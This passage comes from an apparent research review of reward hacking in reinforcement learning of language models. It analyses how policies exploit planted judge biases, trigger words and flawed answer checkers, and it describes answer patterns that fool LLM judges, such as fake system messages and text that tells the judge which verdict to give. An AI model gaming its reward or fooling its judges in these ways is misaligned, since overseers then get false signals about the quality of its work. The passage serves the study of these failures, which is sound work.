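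Their explanation is that training for better answers also reinforces an entangled trigger. If good medical answers tend to end with "feel free to ask", training reinforces that phrase along with the good answers, even before the bonus has much effect. If a trigger accompanies bad answers, it has to spread despite the reward for quality, which discourages it.

The six onsets fit this explanation reasonably well. Onset and odds ratio have a rank correlation of −0.83, though with only six points, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would arise by chance about 6% of the time. Much of the correlation also comes from self-praise, which has the two lowest odds ratios and the two latest onsets. The other four odds ratios lie between 0.86 and 1.09, and the highest goes with only the third-earliest onset.

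The size of the delay is harder to explain. If half of the answers without self-praise succeed, an odds ratio of 0.53 implies that about 35% of those with it do. That might correspond to an average loss of about 0.1 in clean reward, which would reduce the net gain from a bonus of 0.5 to about 0.4. In the simple gradient model, the wait before onset is inversely proportional to the net gain, so it would be about 25% longer. On HealthBench, however, self-praise took almost seven times as long as the tone bias. To produce that delay on its own, the loss in quality would have to cancel more than 0.4 of the bonus.

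A difference in starting rate could produce the delay much more easily. The same model predicts a sevenfold delay for a trigger that is seven times rarer at the start, and it's plausible that Qwen3-4B seldom praised its own medical answers but often ended them warmly. The odds ratio doesn't capture this difference, because it equals 1 whether a phrase appears in half of both good and bad answers or in a thousandth of each. Wang and colleagues use rarity to explain the two runs without exploitation, so rarity probably played some part in the timing of the other six.

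The 60-step measurement window is also a problem, because it is meant to describe the situation before exploitation, but the policy trains with the bonus from the first step. In the HealthBench tone run, the onset came at step 68, only eight steps after the window closed. By then the trigger had to be in at least 16% of responses, so it was probably already spreading during the window.

Entanglement should still matter, especially when the bias is weak. A loss of 0.1 in quality hardly matters when the bonus is 0.5, but it would cancel a bonus of 0.1. CHERRL has no runs with a bonus below 0.3.

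### Whether the policy can produce the trigger

Once a run passed its onset, the trigger usually spread fast. In five of the six runs its incidence rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps. The exception was the format bias on VerInstruct. Wang and colleagues suspected that a model as small as Qwen3-4B has trouble keeping to a strict structure, and tested this by asking it outright for each pattern. The biased judges then checked whether it had complied:

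| Bias | Success when asked (300 trials) |
| --- | --- |
| Lexical | 100% |
| Tone | 98.7% |
| Self-praise | 95% |
| Format | 66% |

The test separates the policy's ability to produce a behavior from its habit of doing so, which a training curve mixes together. Qwen3-4B could praise its own answer on request 95% of the time, yet self-praise had the latest onsets, so the policy evidently had the ability long before training made it a habit. Ability may have been a constraint with the format bias. A failed attempt at the structure earns no bonus, so each attempt earns less on average than an attempt at a simple phrase.

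However, the evidence for this is one slow run and one difficult pattern. Formats are also hard to count, because many ordinary answers have three parts and the text patterns for this run had to exclude plain lists of three items as natural formatting. With an unclear baseline, difficulty and measurement problems could produce the same slow rise.

### Three sizes of the same bonus

Wang and colleagues repeated two of the runs, lexical bias on HealthBench and format bias on VerInstruct, with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. For each run they report the onset and the steps at which the trigger first reached certain prevalence levels. They used lower levels for the format bias because it spread slowly, and smoothed its curve because it was noisy.

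| Bias | Bonus | Onset (range) | Reaches 20% | Middle level | Top level | Steps from 20% to top |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lexical | 0.3 | 133 (133–141) | 139 | 151 (40%) | 168 (60%) | 29 |
| Lexical | 0.5 | 91 (91–95) | 93 | 103 (40%) | 111 (60%) | 18 |
| Lexical | 1.0 | 70 (70–81) | 80 | 91 (40%) | 100 (60%) | 20 |
| Format | 0.3 | 316 (316–360+) | 171 | 227 (25%) | 311 (30%) | 140 |
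| Format | 0.5 | 301 (301–443) | 171 | 224 (25%) | 311 (30%) | 140 |
| Format | 1.0 | 262 (262–360+) | 169 | 218 (25%) | 312 (30%) | 143 |

Making the bonus 3.3 times as large brought the onset forward in both cases, dividing the onset step by 1.9 for the lexical bias and by 1.2 for the format bias. The effect is weaker than proportional, as one would expect from GRPO's normalization. It also agrees with the runs in which Li and colleagues rewarded a small model for negative answers, where a lower weight delayed the takeover but did not prevent it.

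For the lexical bias, larger bonuses saved steps mainly while the trigger phrase was still rare. The phrase took 139 steps to reach 20% with a bonus of 0.3 and 80 steps with a bonus of 1.0. Going from 20% to 60% took 29 steps with a bonus of 0.3 and about 20 with a bonus of 0.5, and doubling the bonus to 1.0 no longer made the phrase spread faster.

Among bonuses as large as the ones tested, knowing the trigger and the task helps more in predicting the onset of exploitation than knowing the exact size of the bonus. At a fixed bonus, the onsets differ by a factor of seven across six runs with different triggers on two datasets. This doesn't show that the kind of bias matters far more than its size in general, because the result depends on which biases and sizes were tested. The sizes differed by a factor of only 3.3, and even the smallest bonus, 0.3, was nearly a third of the whole quality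 scale. A bonus of 0.03 might have delayed the onset by much more than a factor of seven, or prevented exploitation altogether.

### How bonus size affects the measured onset

Even the modest shifts in onset may be partly an artefact, because both of the signals that define the onset depend on the bonus.

With a larger bonus, fewer responses need to contain the trigger for the reward gap to reach a given size. The bonus also changes which responses count as high-scoring, meaning those with a proxy reward of at least 0.99. A bonus of 1.0 gives every response in which the judge finds the trigger a proxy reward of at least 1, so it qualifies however bad it is. With a bonus of 0.3, such a response also needs a clean reward of at least 0.69. Responses without the trigger need a clean reward of at least 0.99 whatever the bonus.

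The last column of the next table shows this for an invented set of answers, 10% of which contain the trigger regardless of quality. In this set, 20% of answers have a clean reward of at least 0.99, 50% have at least 0.69, and 75% have at least 0.49.

| Bonus | Responses with the bonus when the gap is 0.08–0.12 | Clean reward that a trigger response needs to be high-scoring | Trigger share among high scorers in the example |
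| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 27–40% | 0.69 | 22% |
| 0.5 | 16–24% | 0.49 | 29% |
| 1.0 | 8–12% | 0 | 36% |

Even if the two runs produced the same responses, the run with the largest bonus would pass all four thresholds for the trigger share, while the run with the smallest bonus would pass only two.

Adjusting the gap thresholds to the bonus would correct for its effect on the gap. The appendix gives thresholds for a bonus of 0.5 and mentions no adjustment for the other sizes, and the results don't make clear whether there was one. With the same thresholds throughout, the lexical run with a bonus of 0.3 could not reach its onset until at least 27% of responses received the bonus. Yet its onset is at step 133, six steps before the trigger reached 20% of responses. Either Wang and colleagues lowered the threshold for this run, or the biased judge found the trigger in many responses that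 the text patterns missed. With a bonus of 1.0, however, the onset came ten steps before the 20% mark, compared with two steps at 0.5, a difference that unadjusted thresholds would tend to produce.

The steps at which the trigger reached a fixed prevalence are a better guide than the onsets. For the format bias, the onset moved 54 steps earlier as the bonus grew, but the three-part structure spread at almost the same pace each time. It reached 20% prevalence at steps 171, 171 and 169, and 30% at steps 311, 311 and 312. Most or all of the shift in onset therefore seems to come from how onset is measured.

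If a bonus of 1.0 spreads the structure no faster than a bonus of 0.3, something other than the bonus may be spreading it. The clean judge might have a natural flaw that favours three-part answers, though the structure's odds ratio of 0.86 is weak evidence against that. The team also trained a model on VerInstruct with no planted bias, and counting the three-part answers in that run would help show whether the bonus is responsible. If they became just as common there, the format run would not be an example of a policy exploiting a planted bias.

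For the lexical bias, bonus size has a similar effect under this measure. The phrase reached 20% 1.7 times as fast with the largest bonus as with the smallest, close to the factor of 1.9 from the onsets. But this measure may also favor the larger bonus. The paper defines "shortcut prevalence" as the share of high-scoring responses that contain the trigger, and a larger bonus would raise that share directly if the dose test uses the same definition. Counting the trigger in all responses would avoid this problem.

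### What the dose test implies for the odds ratio

The purpose of the dose test was to check that the conclusions about entanglement and difficulty hold for other bonus sizes. For entanglement, two biases on two different datasets provide very little to check, and what they provide is mostly unfavourable. The lexical bias always had the earlier onset, so by the theory it should have had the higher odds ratio:

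| Bonus | Lexical, first 30 steps | Format, first 30 steps | Lexical, first 60 steps | Format, first 60 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| 1.0 | 0.81 | 1.07 | 0.87 | 0.95 |

Over the first 60 steps, the lexical bias had a higher odds ratio than the format bias only with a bonus of 0.5, the size used in the main experiments. Over the first 30 steps, when the bonus had had less time to influence the policy, the format bias had the higher odds ratio at every bonus size.

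The table also shows roughly how precise the odds ratio is. If entanglement is a property of the trigger and the task, it should be about the same at the start of all three lexical runs, but over 60 steps it varied from 0.79 to 0.91. Differences of around 0.1 between biases are therefore too small to support an explanation. Only the contrast between self-praise, at 0.53 and 0.57, and the other biases is large enough, and it concerns a single kind of bias.

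### One run per setting

Wang and colleagues describe one run for each combination of dataset and bias and mention no repetitions with different random seeds. They obtain the ranges around their onsets by varying the thresholds within a run, so the range of 91–95 for the lexical bias does not mean that a second run would have its onset near step 91. When a trigger is rare, the onset depends heavily on which responses the policy happens to sample in the early steps. The shift from 91 to 70 between bonuses of 0.5 and 1.0 could easily be run-to-run variation, though the shift from 133 to 70 is harder to explain that way.

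The runs were not repeated because they took so much computing time. The training took about 2,000 hours in total on Nvidia H100 processors. It included at least 14 runs (eight for the main experiment, four more for the dose test and two without a bias), so the average run took at most about 140 hours. Repeating each of the six runs in the dose test five times would have taken more computing time than the entire project.

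Smaller experiments can more easily be repeated with several seeds. Moya and colleagues, who studied a flawed checker, ran a GRPO experiment with five seeds and only 320 sampled responses per run. On average, the checker's acceptance rate rose from 69.5% to 99.4% while correctness fell from 30.5% to 2.2%, and acceptance rose and correctness fell in every run. However, more than half of the responses were already hacks when training began, so the agreement between seeds is only weak evidence that they would also agree on the timing of a rare trigger.

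Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that nearly all their analysis uses Qwen3-4B. A larger model might follow strict formats more easily and might start with quite different tendencies.

### A bonus for the word "absolutely"

A much simpler experiment shows how little it can take. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, wanted to know whether models that write out their reasoning before they answer are more prone to reward hacking. Their judge was a reward model, a network trained on human preferences to give each response a single score. They added 6.81 points to the score, half a standard deviation, whenever a response contained the word "absolutely". They then trained two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, one that reasons first and one that answers directly, and counted the responses with the word:

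| Training step | Answers directly | Reasons first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3% | 1% |
| 40 | 3% | 15% |
| 70 | 19% | 96% |
| 100 | 95% | 96% |

Both models ended up using the word in almost every response. The model that answers directly showed no change for 40 steps, so a developer who stopped the run then would have concluded that the bias was harmless. Over the last 30 steps, its use of the word rose from 19% to 95% of responses.

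Measured in standard deviations of the score, this bonus was smaller than any in CHERRL. Scores between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above 0.5, so even CHERRL's smallest bonus, 0.3, was at least 0.6 standard deviations, and probably more. Even so, the word took over within 100 steps, faster than most of the CHERRL triggers. It is easy to add to an answer, any model can produce it, and some responses already contained it at the start. In their main GRPO runs, Bhaskar and colleagues sampled eight responses to each of 64 prompts per step. With the same settings, if 1% to 3% of responses contain the word, the first step already includes 5 to 15 rewarded examples.

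The comparison between the two models goes against the simple theory. The reasoning model used the word only a third as often at the start, so it should have taken longer, but it was far ahead by step 40. Rounded percentages can't explain a reversal this large. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that reasoning models seem to exploit a hackable reward sooner. Each model has only one series of figures, so the difference could be due to chance. If the effect is real, the starting rate predicts timing well only when comparing policies that generate their answers in the same way.

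The experiment uses only one bonus size, so it adds a single point to the dose-response curve, and the position of that point is uncertain. GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, and their scores probably vary less than scores across different prompts. If the half standard deviation was calculated over all responses, the bonus was probably more than half a standard deviation of the scores that GRPO compared.

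The effect of a bonus may also depend on the training algorithm. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares three algorithms on an extreme artificial reward for a template. It finds GRPO the most consistently resistant, with hacking rates of 48% to 53% across model sizes, and attributes this to GRPO normalizing rewards within each group, which dilutes extreme values. RLOO, which doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, was vulnerable at both 2 and 8 billion parameters. DAPO was about as vulnerable as RLOO in the smaller model but had the lowest hacking rate in the larger one, at 45.5%. Since DAPO normalizes rewards the same way GRPO does, normalization can't be the whole explanation.

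## Experiments that plant false acceptances in an automatic checker

When a checker accepts a wrong answer, it gives that answer the maximum reward instead of the minimum, so an experimenter can weaken the bias only by making these errors rarer or by confining them to fewer responses or prompts. In the experiments that do this, the outcome depends much more on which wrong answers the checker accepts than on how many.

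### Random errors and the size of the learning signal

The natural control condition is a checker that errs at random, because the policy can't learn to cause such errors. Let FP be its false-positive rate and FN its false-negative rate, the probability that it rejects a correct answer. A correct answer then earns 1 − FN on average and a wrong one earns FP, so the average reward for being correct instead of wrong is

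$$J = (1 - \mathrm{FN}) - \mathrm{FP} = 1 - \mathrm{FP} - \mathrm{FN}$$

For an exact checker, J is 1. If both error rates are 20%, J is 0.6, so correct answers still receive more reward on average than wrong ones, but the gap is 40% smaller. At J = 0 the reward is unrelated to correctness, and below zero wrong answers receive more on average than correct ones.

GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. *Rate or Fate?* derives that the average advantage of correct answers exceeds that of wrong ones by J/√(q(1 − q)), where q is the share of all answers that the checker accepts. When half of the answers are wrong, this gap is 2 with an exact checker and 1.2 when both error rates are 20%. The paper also predicts that, without a drift penalty, training with any positive J eventually reaches the accuracy of clean training but takes longer, and that accuracy falls if J is negative.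 In runs on Python problems with a 3-billion-parameter model, the switch between rising and falling accuracy occurred at J = 0.

The delay can be long, however. In this model, the share of wrong answers eventually falls in inverse proportion to the square of the training time if the checker never rejects a correct answer, but only in inverse proportion to the time if it rejects any. Cutting the remaining errors to a tenth then takes ten times as many steps instead of about three times, so a run of fixed length can end with a real loss of accuracy.

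Random errors with the same J can also have different effects. Gupta and Joshi report final scores from the *Rate or Fate?* runs at J = 0.3, where the policy reached 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, against 20.8 with clean rewards. GRPO's normalization could explain the difference. Suppose 80% of answers are wrong. With 10% false positives and 60% false negatives, the checker accepts 16% of all answers, and the gap in average normalized reward between correct and wrong answers is 0.82. With the two rates swapped, it accepts 66% and the gap is 0.63. On easy problems, where 80% of answers are correct, the gap is larger when most errors are false positives.

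### How much random error training tolerates

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems with three unit tests each. Each time a problem came up in their main experiment, they used a fixed probability to decide at random whether to reverse every test result for the whole group of responses. They then scored the model on 90 other problems with the correct test results.

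At every noise rate tested up to 20%, the late-training score stayed within 1 point of the clean run's 89.0. The loss was 1.4 points at 25% noise and 2.0 at 30%, and performance dropped substantially at noise rates of 40% and above. These figures are imprecise because each setting had three to six runs. The 95% interval at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

Reversing a whole group turns every reward r into 1 − r, so each advantage keeps its size and changes its sign. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is (1 − p)A − pA = (1 − 2p)A, which is the clean advantage times J. At 30% noise, the average update still points the right way, at 40% of its clean strength.

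Errors that strike single responses disturb the comparison itself. Plesner and colleagues compared four ways of reversing 10% of the test results, all with the same effect on the average reward of any given response:

| What the noise reverses | Best score, Qwen3 8B | Best score, GLM4 9B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 90.0 | 90.5 |
| All tests for a whole group | 89.1 | 90.0 |
| One test for a whole group | 89.3 | 89.1 |
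| All tests for a single response | 86.4 | 86.6 |
| One test for a single response | 85.4 | 87.5 |

Most of these settings had only one or two runs, but both models did worse with noise on single responses. So even for random errors, the same error rate can lower performance by 1 point or by 4.

The review by Gupta and Joshi includes cases that are more tolerant of noise and cases that are less so. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark with the rewards for 40% of the questions reversed, close to the 75.9% it reached without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed, although J was still 0.4. In other experiments, which used a KL penalty and omitted the usual limit on the size of each update, random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Restoring the limit in a short test recovered about 6 points, so the training setup probably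 accounts for part of that loss.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B is an exception in the opposite direction. It gained 21.4 points on the same benchmark from entirely random rewards, compared with 29.1 points from correct ones. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause, but one possible explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the benchmark's questions. An apparently high tolerance for noise in one model family may therefore have little to do with the reward.

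### Planted errors that the policy can learn to cause

Egashira and colleagues compared random errors with systematic ones on the same task. The policy had to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for up to 500 steps with DAPO, sampling four responses to each of 64 new problems per step. They chose the difficulty so that both models started at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% when trained with an exact checker.

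In each run they planted one kind of error. Some checkers accepted or rejected answers at random. Others accepted any answer close enough to the correct one, or any response containing a certain word. Yet others rejected correct answers written in a common mathematical format. The table gives the share of correct answers on 500 new problems after training:

| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
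| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 20% of wrong answers | 84.0% | 89.7% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts answers within 100% of the correct one | 66.9% | 50.8% |
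| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

A checker that accepted half of all wrong answers at random lowered Qwen's score by 3.4 points, while one that was exact except for one word lowered it by 85. The plateaus and the collapse recurred in three runs with different random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter model.

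The plateau and the collapse also differed in what the policy could still do. With 16 attempts at each problem, Qwen's "Certainly" policy solved 90.0% of the problems, about the same as after clean training. It could still do the arithmetic but hadn't learned to do it reliably. The "python" policy solved only 4.0% with 16 attempts, compared with 86.2% for the model before training, so it had lost an ability it started with.

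### Why one word stalled training and another ruined it

In both policies, the reward for the trigger word reinforced a whole way of answering rather than just adding the word to the usual answer, and the harm the word did depended on that way of answering. The policy rewarded for "Certainly" wrote "Certainly! Let's solve the arithmetic problem step by step" and then mostly did so. The policy rewarded for "python" wrote some code followed by a made-up output, such as −33.054 for a sum whose answer is 79.637.

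Egashira and colleagues measure this association with the conditional advantage, C(t):

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i)$$

Here S_t is the set of responses that contain trigger t, and A* is the advantage each response would get from an exact checker. C(t) is positive if responses with the trigger are correct more often than the others in their groups.

This is close to the odds ratio that Wang and colleagues used in CHERRL, but Egashira and colleagues measured it on 10,240 responses from the untrained model, so the planted reward couldn't affect it. They then chose three-word phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of responses and trained a separate OLMo policy for each of roughly 60 phrases, with a checker that accepted any response containing the phrase. Four of them illustrate the pattern:

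| Phrase | Starting rate | Conditional advantage | Final share correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Phrases that accompany correct answers spread even when they are rarer, because the policy learns them along with the arithmetic. Learning plateaus once every response contains the phrase. A phrase that accompanies wrong answers has to spread before the policy learns to solve the problems. "Let me verify" didn't spread in time and faded, so the checker's flaw did almost no harm. "Reason step by" did spread in time, and the policy ended up repeating the prompt instead of answering.

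The associations were weak in all four cases. A single correct answer in a group of four has an advantage of +1.73, so a conditional advantage of −0.13 reflects only a slight tendency to accompany wrong answers. The self-praise bias in CHERRL fits the same pattern, since it had the weakest association with good answers and did the most damage.

In the last two rows, a doubling of the starting rate coincides with the change from a harmless flaw to a disastrous one, but the starting rate may not be the only cause. "Reason step by" comes from the prompt, so the policy can produce it by copying, which may be easier to reinforce than a remark about verification. Each phrase also had only one run. The experiment doesn't cover very rare triggers, since even a starting rate of 5% is about 13 responses per step.

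The four phrases don't support Gupta and Joshi's summary that the loss of accuracy follows the conditional advantage times the starting rate. "To the result" has the highest product but lowered accuracy by about 20 points, while "let me verify" has a slightly negative product and lowered accuracy by almost nothing. A single product can't measure both whether the trigger spreads and what spreads with it.

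A simulation by Moya and colleagues isolates the starting rate better, although its policy was a simple statistical model. They kept a flawed checker fixed and changed only the share of accepted answers that were wrong at the start of training. Correctness improved during training when that share was 10%, rose and then fell when it was 30%, and fell from the beginning when it was 50%.

The starting rate can also be zero. When Egashira and colleagues repeated the "python" experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions, the model never wrote the word, and training went much as it did with an exact checker. "Certainly" did more harm to this model than to the base model, probably because an instruction-trained model gives many correct answers without opening with the word, so rewarding the word brings little benefit.

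### Triggers that the checker accepts only some of the time

Egashira and colleagues also lowered the rate at which the checker accepted each trigger, which is the closest to a dose-response experiment for checkers. With "Certainly" and with approximate answers, training improved as the acceptance rate fell. With "python", the change was more abrupt. At an acceptance rate of 100%, performance collapsed. At 80%, training was much slower, and Qwen's performance fell toward collapse at first but began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, the policies didn't exploit the word at all, and training was only slightly slower than with an exact checker.

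A trigger has to do better than the average response, which may not last at an acceptance rate of 50%. Policies start with about 20% correct answers, so the trigger has an edge at first but loses it once half of the ordinary answers are correct. At 80%, it keeps the edge until the policy is nearly as good as it would become with clean training. This explains the result at 50% better than Gupta and Joshi do when they attribute it to a conditional advantage that was too low. Egashira and colleagues define conditional advantage using an exact checker, so it is the same at every acceptance rate and can't be the reason.

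The formula for J may explain Qwen's recovery. At an acceptance rate of 80%, a wrong answer with the trigger receives an average reward of 0.8, and a correct one receives 1. J is therefore 0.2 among responses with the trigger, and the policy can still learn to answer correctly even if every response contains "python". At 100%, J is zero because wrong answers with the trigger receive as much reward as correct ones, so the step from 80% to 100% could matter more than its size suggests. Three acceptance rates are too few to test this properly.

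Other runs used the flawed checker on only some of the training steps and an exact checker on the rest. Using the exact checker on every tenth step was enough to turn the plateaus into delays. With the trigger "python", performance still collapsed on that schedule, and preventing the collapse required the exact checker on every second step. In most of these runs, the trigger still spread to nearly all responses. The policy learned to combine it with correct arithmetic, which satisfied both checkers.

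### Why the error rate is a poor measure of dose

A checker's initial error rate does not reliably predict how much it will harm training. Egashira and colleagues removed half of the range accepted by the checker that allowed approximate answers. If the correct answer is 100, for example, the original checker might accept anything from 90 to 110, and the new one only from 100 to 110. The new checker makes strictly fewer errors at the start, but the policies trained with it ended up worse, especially OLMo, whose performance collapsed instead of levelling off.

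With the symmetric range, an imprecise policy does best by aiming at the correct answer, 100, because mistakes in both directions count as correct. With the one-sided range, about half of its mistakes fail if it aims at 100, so aiming at 105 is safer. A policy trained with the narrower range therefore learns to overestimate.

A much wider range does not necessarily do much more harm either. Accepting answers within 100% of the correct one instead of within 10% lowered final accuracy by only 2 to 4 points. For approximate answers, the false-positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50, after which the policy had little left to learn from. The instruction-trained model could already produce nearly correct answers, and its performance collapsed at every tolerance except the smallest, 0.01%.

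False negatives give the opposite mismatch. One checker rejected every answer in English, so it initially rejected almost every correct answer and J was close to zero. The policies still learned the task, but later. Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo filled its answers with repeated English words that confused the language detector.

Some systematic errors are also hard to exploit. When the checker accepted any response whose length fell within a set interval, the false-positive rate stayed below 30% in most runs, and training only slowed down. The rate rose further when the interval was wide or was around 300, about the average response length after clean training. Apparently, the policy could exploit an interval more easily if it was already producing responses of that length.

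A false-positive rate also depends on the wrong answers used to measure it. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) wrote deliberately flawed checkers for arithmetic, software commands and code, which accepted 83%, 87% and 56%, respectively, of wrong answers designed to fool them. He also tested an existing mathematics checker, which accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers, as judged by a stricter checker. All ten contained the right number in the text but not as a marked final answer. The checker accepted every answer of this type, so a trigger can work every time even when the overall false-positive rate is only 17%.

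Ray also counted how many attempts a random search needed to find a wrong answer that the checker accepted. Two attempts were enough in 94 of 100 trials for arithmetic and 98 of 100 for software commands. This speed mostly reflects the pool of answers he searched. If about 75% of the pool were such answers, two draws would find one 94% of the time. If only 1% were, it would take about 300 draws to have a 95% chance of finding one. The experiment trained no language model, but it shows how directly discovery depends on how common accepted wrong answers are in the pool.

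### Wrong answers accepted on many prompts or on few

The words that Egashira and colleagues planted worked on every prompt. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) studies wrong answers that work on only some prompts. It varies how many prompts each error covers while keeping the checker's error rate constant.

Their policy was a tiny language model with about 100,000 parameters that gave two-digit answers to 64 multiplication problems, from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9. Since there were only 100 possible answers, they could calculate the exact probability of each one. On every problem, the checker accepted the correct product and one wrong answer. They define the universality of a wrong answer, u, as the share of problems on which the checker accepts it. At u = 1, the checker accepts the same wrong answer, such as "77", on every problem, and at u = 1/64 it accepts a different one on each. In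 both cases the checker accepts one of the 99 wrong answers to each problem, so its false-positive rate is the same.

Universality matters because all problems share the same parameters, so training on one problem also changes the answers to others. Suppose the policy is equally likely to answer "77" on every problem, and the checker accepts a share V of all its answers. On a problem where the checker accepts "77", this answer earns 1 − V more than average, and on the others it earns V less than average. If these effects carry over equally between problems, the total push on "77" is proportional to

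$$u(1 - V) - (1 - u)V = u - V$$

Training therefore strengthens a wrong answer if the share of problems on which the checker accepts it exceeds the policy's overall acceptance rate, V. This is the theory's condition of above-average acceptance, applied across prompts. At V = 0.5, training strengthens an answer that is accepted on 80% of problems and weakens one that is accepted on 10%. Once V reaches 0.9, it weakens both. The checker's false-positive rate doesn't appear in the formula.

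The starting policy had learned to give the accepted wrong answers occasionally, so that on average 12.8% of its accepted answers to a problem were wrong. This share changed as follows during training:

| Training method | Change at u = 1/64 | Change at u = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact gradients, cautious learning rate | −10.4 points | +2.8 points |
| Exact gradients, learning rate three times as high | −9.8 points | +60.0 points |
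| GRPO, groups of eight | −10.3 points | +66.3 points |

In the first row, the ten runs at u = 1 ended with between 2% and 56% of accepted answers wrong, and the median was slightly below the starting share. Wide acceptance in these runs mainly prevented training from removing the wrong answers, while with the other two methods it made wrong answers dominate. Under GRPO, training switched from suppressing wrong answers to amplifying them at a universality of about 0.27.

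To test whether shared parameters were responsible, Li, Pandey and Chen gave each problem its own copy of the network. Universality then had almost no effect. Each doubling of u raised the share of wrong answers by 0.2 points, compared with 2.1 points for the shared network. In a further experiment, they varied both universality and the false-positive rate eightfold. Universality accounted for 43% of the variation in how far wrong answers gained on correct ones, and the false-positive rate for 12%.

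Exploitation also depended on which problems the starting policy answered wrongly. In the main experiment, the policy gave each wrong answer mostly on the problems where the checker accepted it, so rejections rarely offset the reward, and exploitation rose gradually with u. When training instead started from a policy that gave the same wrong answer on all problems, it suppressed that answer even if the checker accepted it on half of them. A flaw that works on only some prompts is therefore more dangerous if the policy already distinguishes those prompts from the rest.

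Whether this holds for large language models is unknown. Their shared errors are more likely to be habits, such as writing code or rounding, than identical strings. The direction of the effect also depends on the training settings. At the two highest learning rates, even wrong answers that worked on only one problem became more common. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports a result from a larger model that fits only in part. It finds no amplification of errors specific to single programming tasks, but no clear suppression in most cases either.

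In their last experiment, Li, Pandey and Chen used a checker that accepted two wrong answers on each of 64 problems. One was the same for every problem, and the other was specific to that problem. They compared two repairs that each removed one false acceptance per problem. Final accuracy was 98.7% after removing the shared answer and 90.9% after removing the specific ones. At a higher learning rate, the difference grew to 38 points. The checker's average reward was at least 0.973 in all these runs, so it could not be used to tell which repair had worked.

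## Experiments that set how often the policy produces the exploit

Researchers can also change the policy instead of the judge. Lyu and colleagues used real judges with unplanted flaws, and fine-tuned the policy beforehand to produce, at chosen rates, answers that fool those judges. This separates the two factors of exposure, because the experimenters control how often the policy initially produces the exploit, while the acceptance rate depends on the judge.

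### Fourteen answer patterns at three doses

The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, had to solve mathematics problems with whole-number answers, and the judge had to compare its answer with the correct one. Language models used as judges sometimes accept answers that contain no mathematics. Lyu and colleagues studied 14 patterns of this kind, 13 of them from earlier work by Huang and colleagues. Some are a lone punctuation mark or random characters, while others assert that the answer is correct, imitate a system message, or tell the judge what verdict to give. The 14th, from *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, is a stock phrase that introduces reasoning but gives none.

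Lyu and colleagues chose one wording for each pattern in advance and measured how often seven judges accepted it. The wording matters because the acceptance rate of a single string can differ from the average for its pattern by up to 67 percentage points. One judge accepted each string on at most 0.4% of the problems, while another accepted an unsupported claim of proof on 90%.

To set the starting rates, they fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of these with the chosen strings. They divided the patterns at random into three groups and rotated the doses:

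| Share of examples for each pattern | Group A (5 patterns) | Group B (5 patterns) | Group C (4 patterns) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting policy 0 | 0.3% | 1.2% | 4.0% |
| Starting policy 1 | 1.2% | 4.0% | 0.3% |
| Starting policy 2 | 4.0% | 0.3% | 1.2% |

This arrangement is a Latin square, in which each dose occurs once in each row and each column. Every pattern therefore gets a low, a medium and a high dose against the same judge. If the patterns that judges accept most readily had always received the highest dose, nobody could tell whether the dose or the ease of acceptance mattered.

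After fine-tuning, the team sampled 4,000 responses per policy and problem set to measure the actual starting rates, and recorded every exposure before training. The main experiment had 36 runs. Of these, 24 covered every combination of four judges, two sets of problems (hard and easy) and three starting policies. Nine more used three other judges on hard problems, to test whether the results carried over. The last three were controls whose fine-tuning data contained none of the strings.

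### Which pattern the policy exploited first

The policy exploited at least one pattern in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest acceptance rate in only six of these runs and the highest starting rate in only two, and in five it had neither.

Lyu and colleagues also tested how well each measure separates exploited patterns from unexploited ones, using the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen exploited pattern scores higher than a randomly chosen unexploited one. In the 24 runs with the first four judges, the AUROC was 0.974 for exposure, 0.937 for the acceptance rate and 0.847 for the starting rate. The acceptance rate probably does so well because many of the comparisons are easy, as a policy can't exploit a pattern that the judge never accepts. It is harder to predict which of several accepted patterns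 the policy will exploit, and the starting rate makes more difference there.

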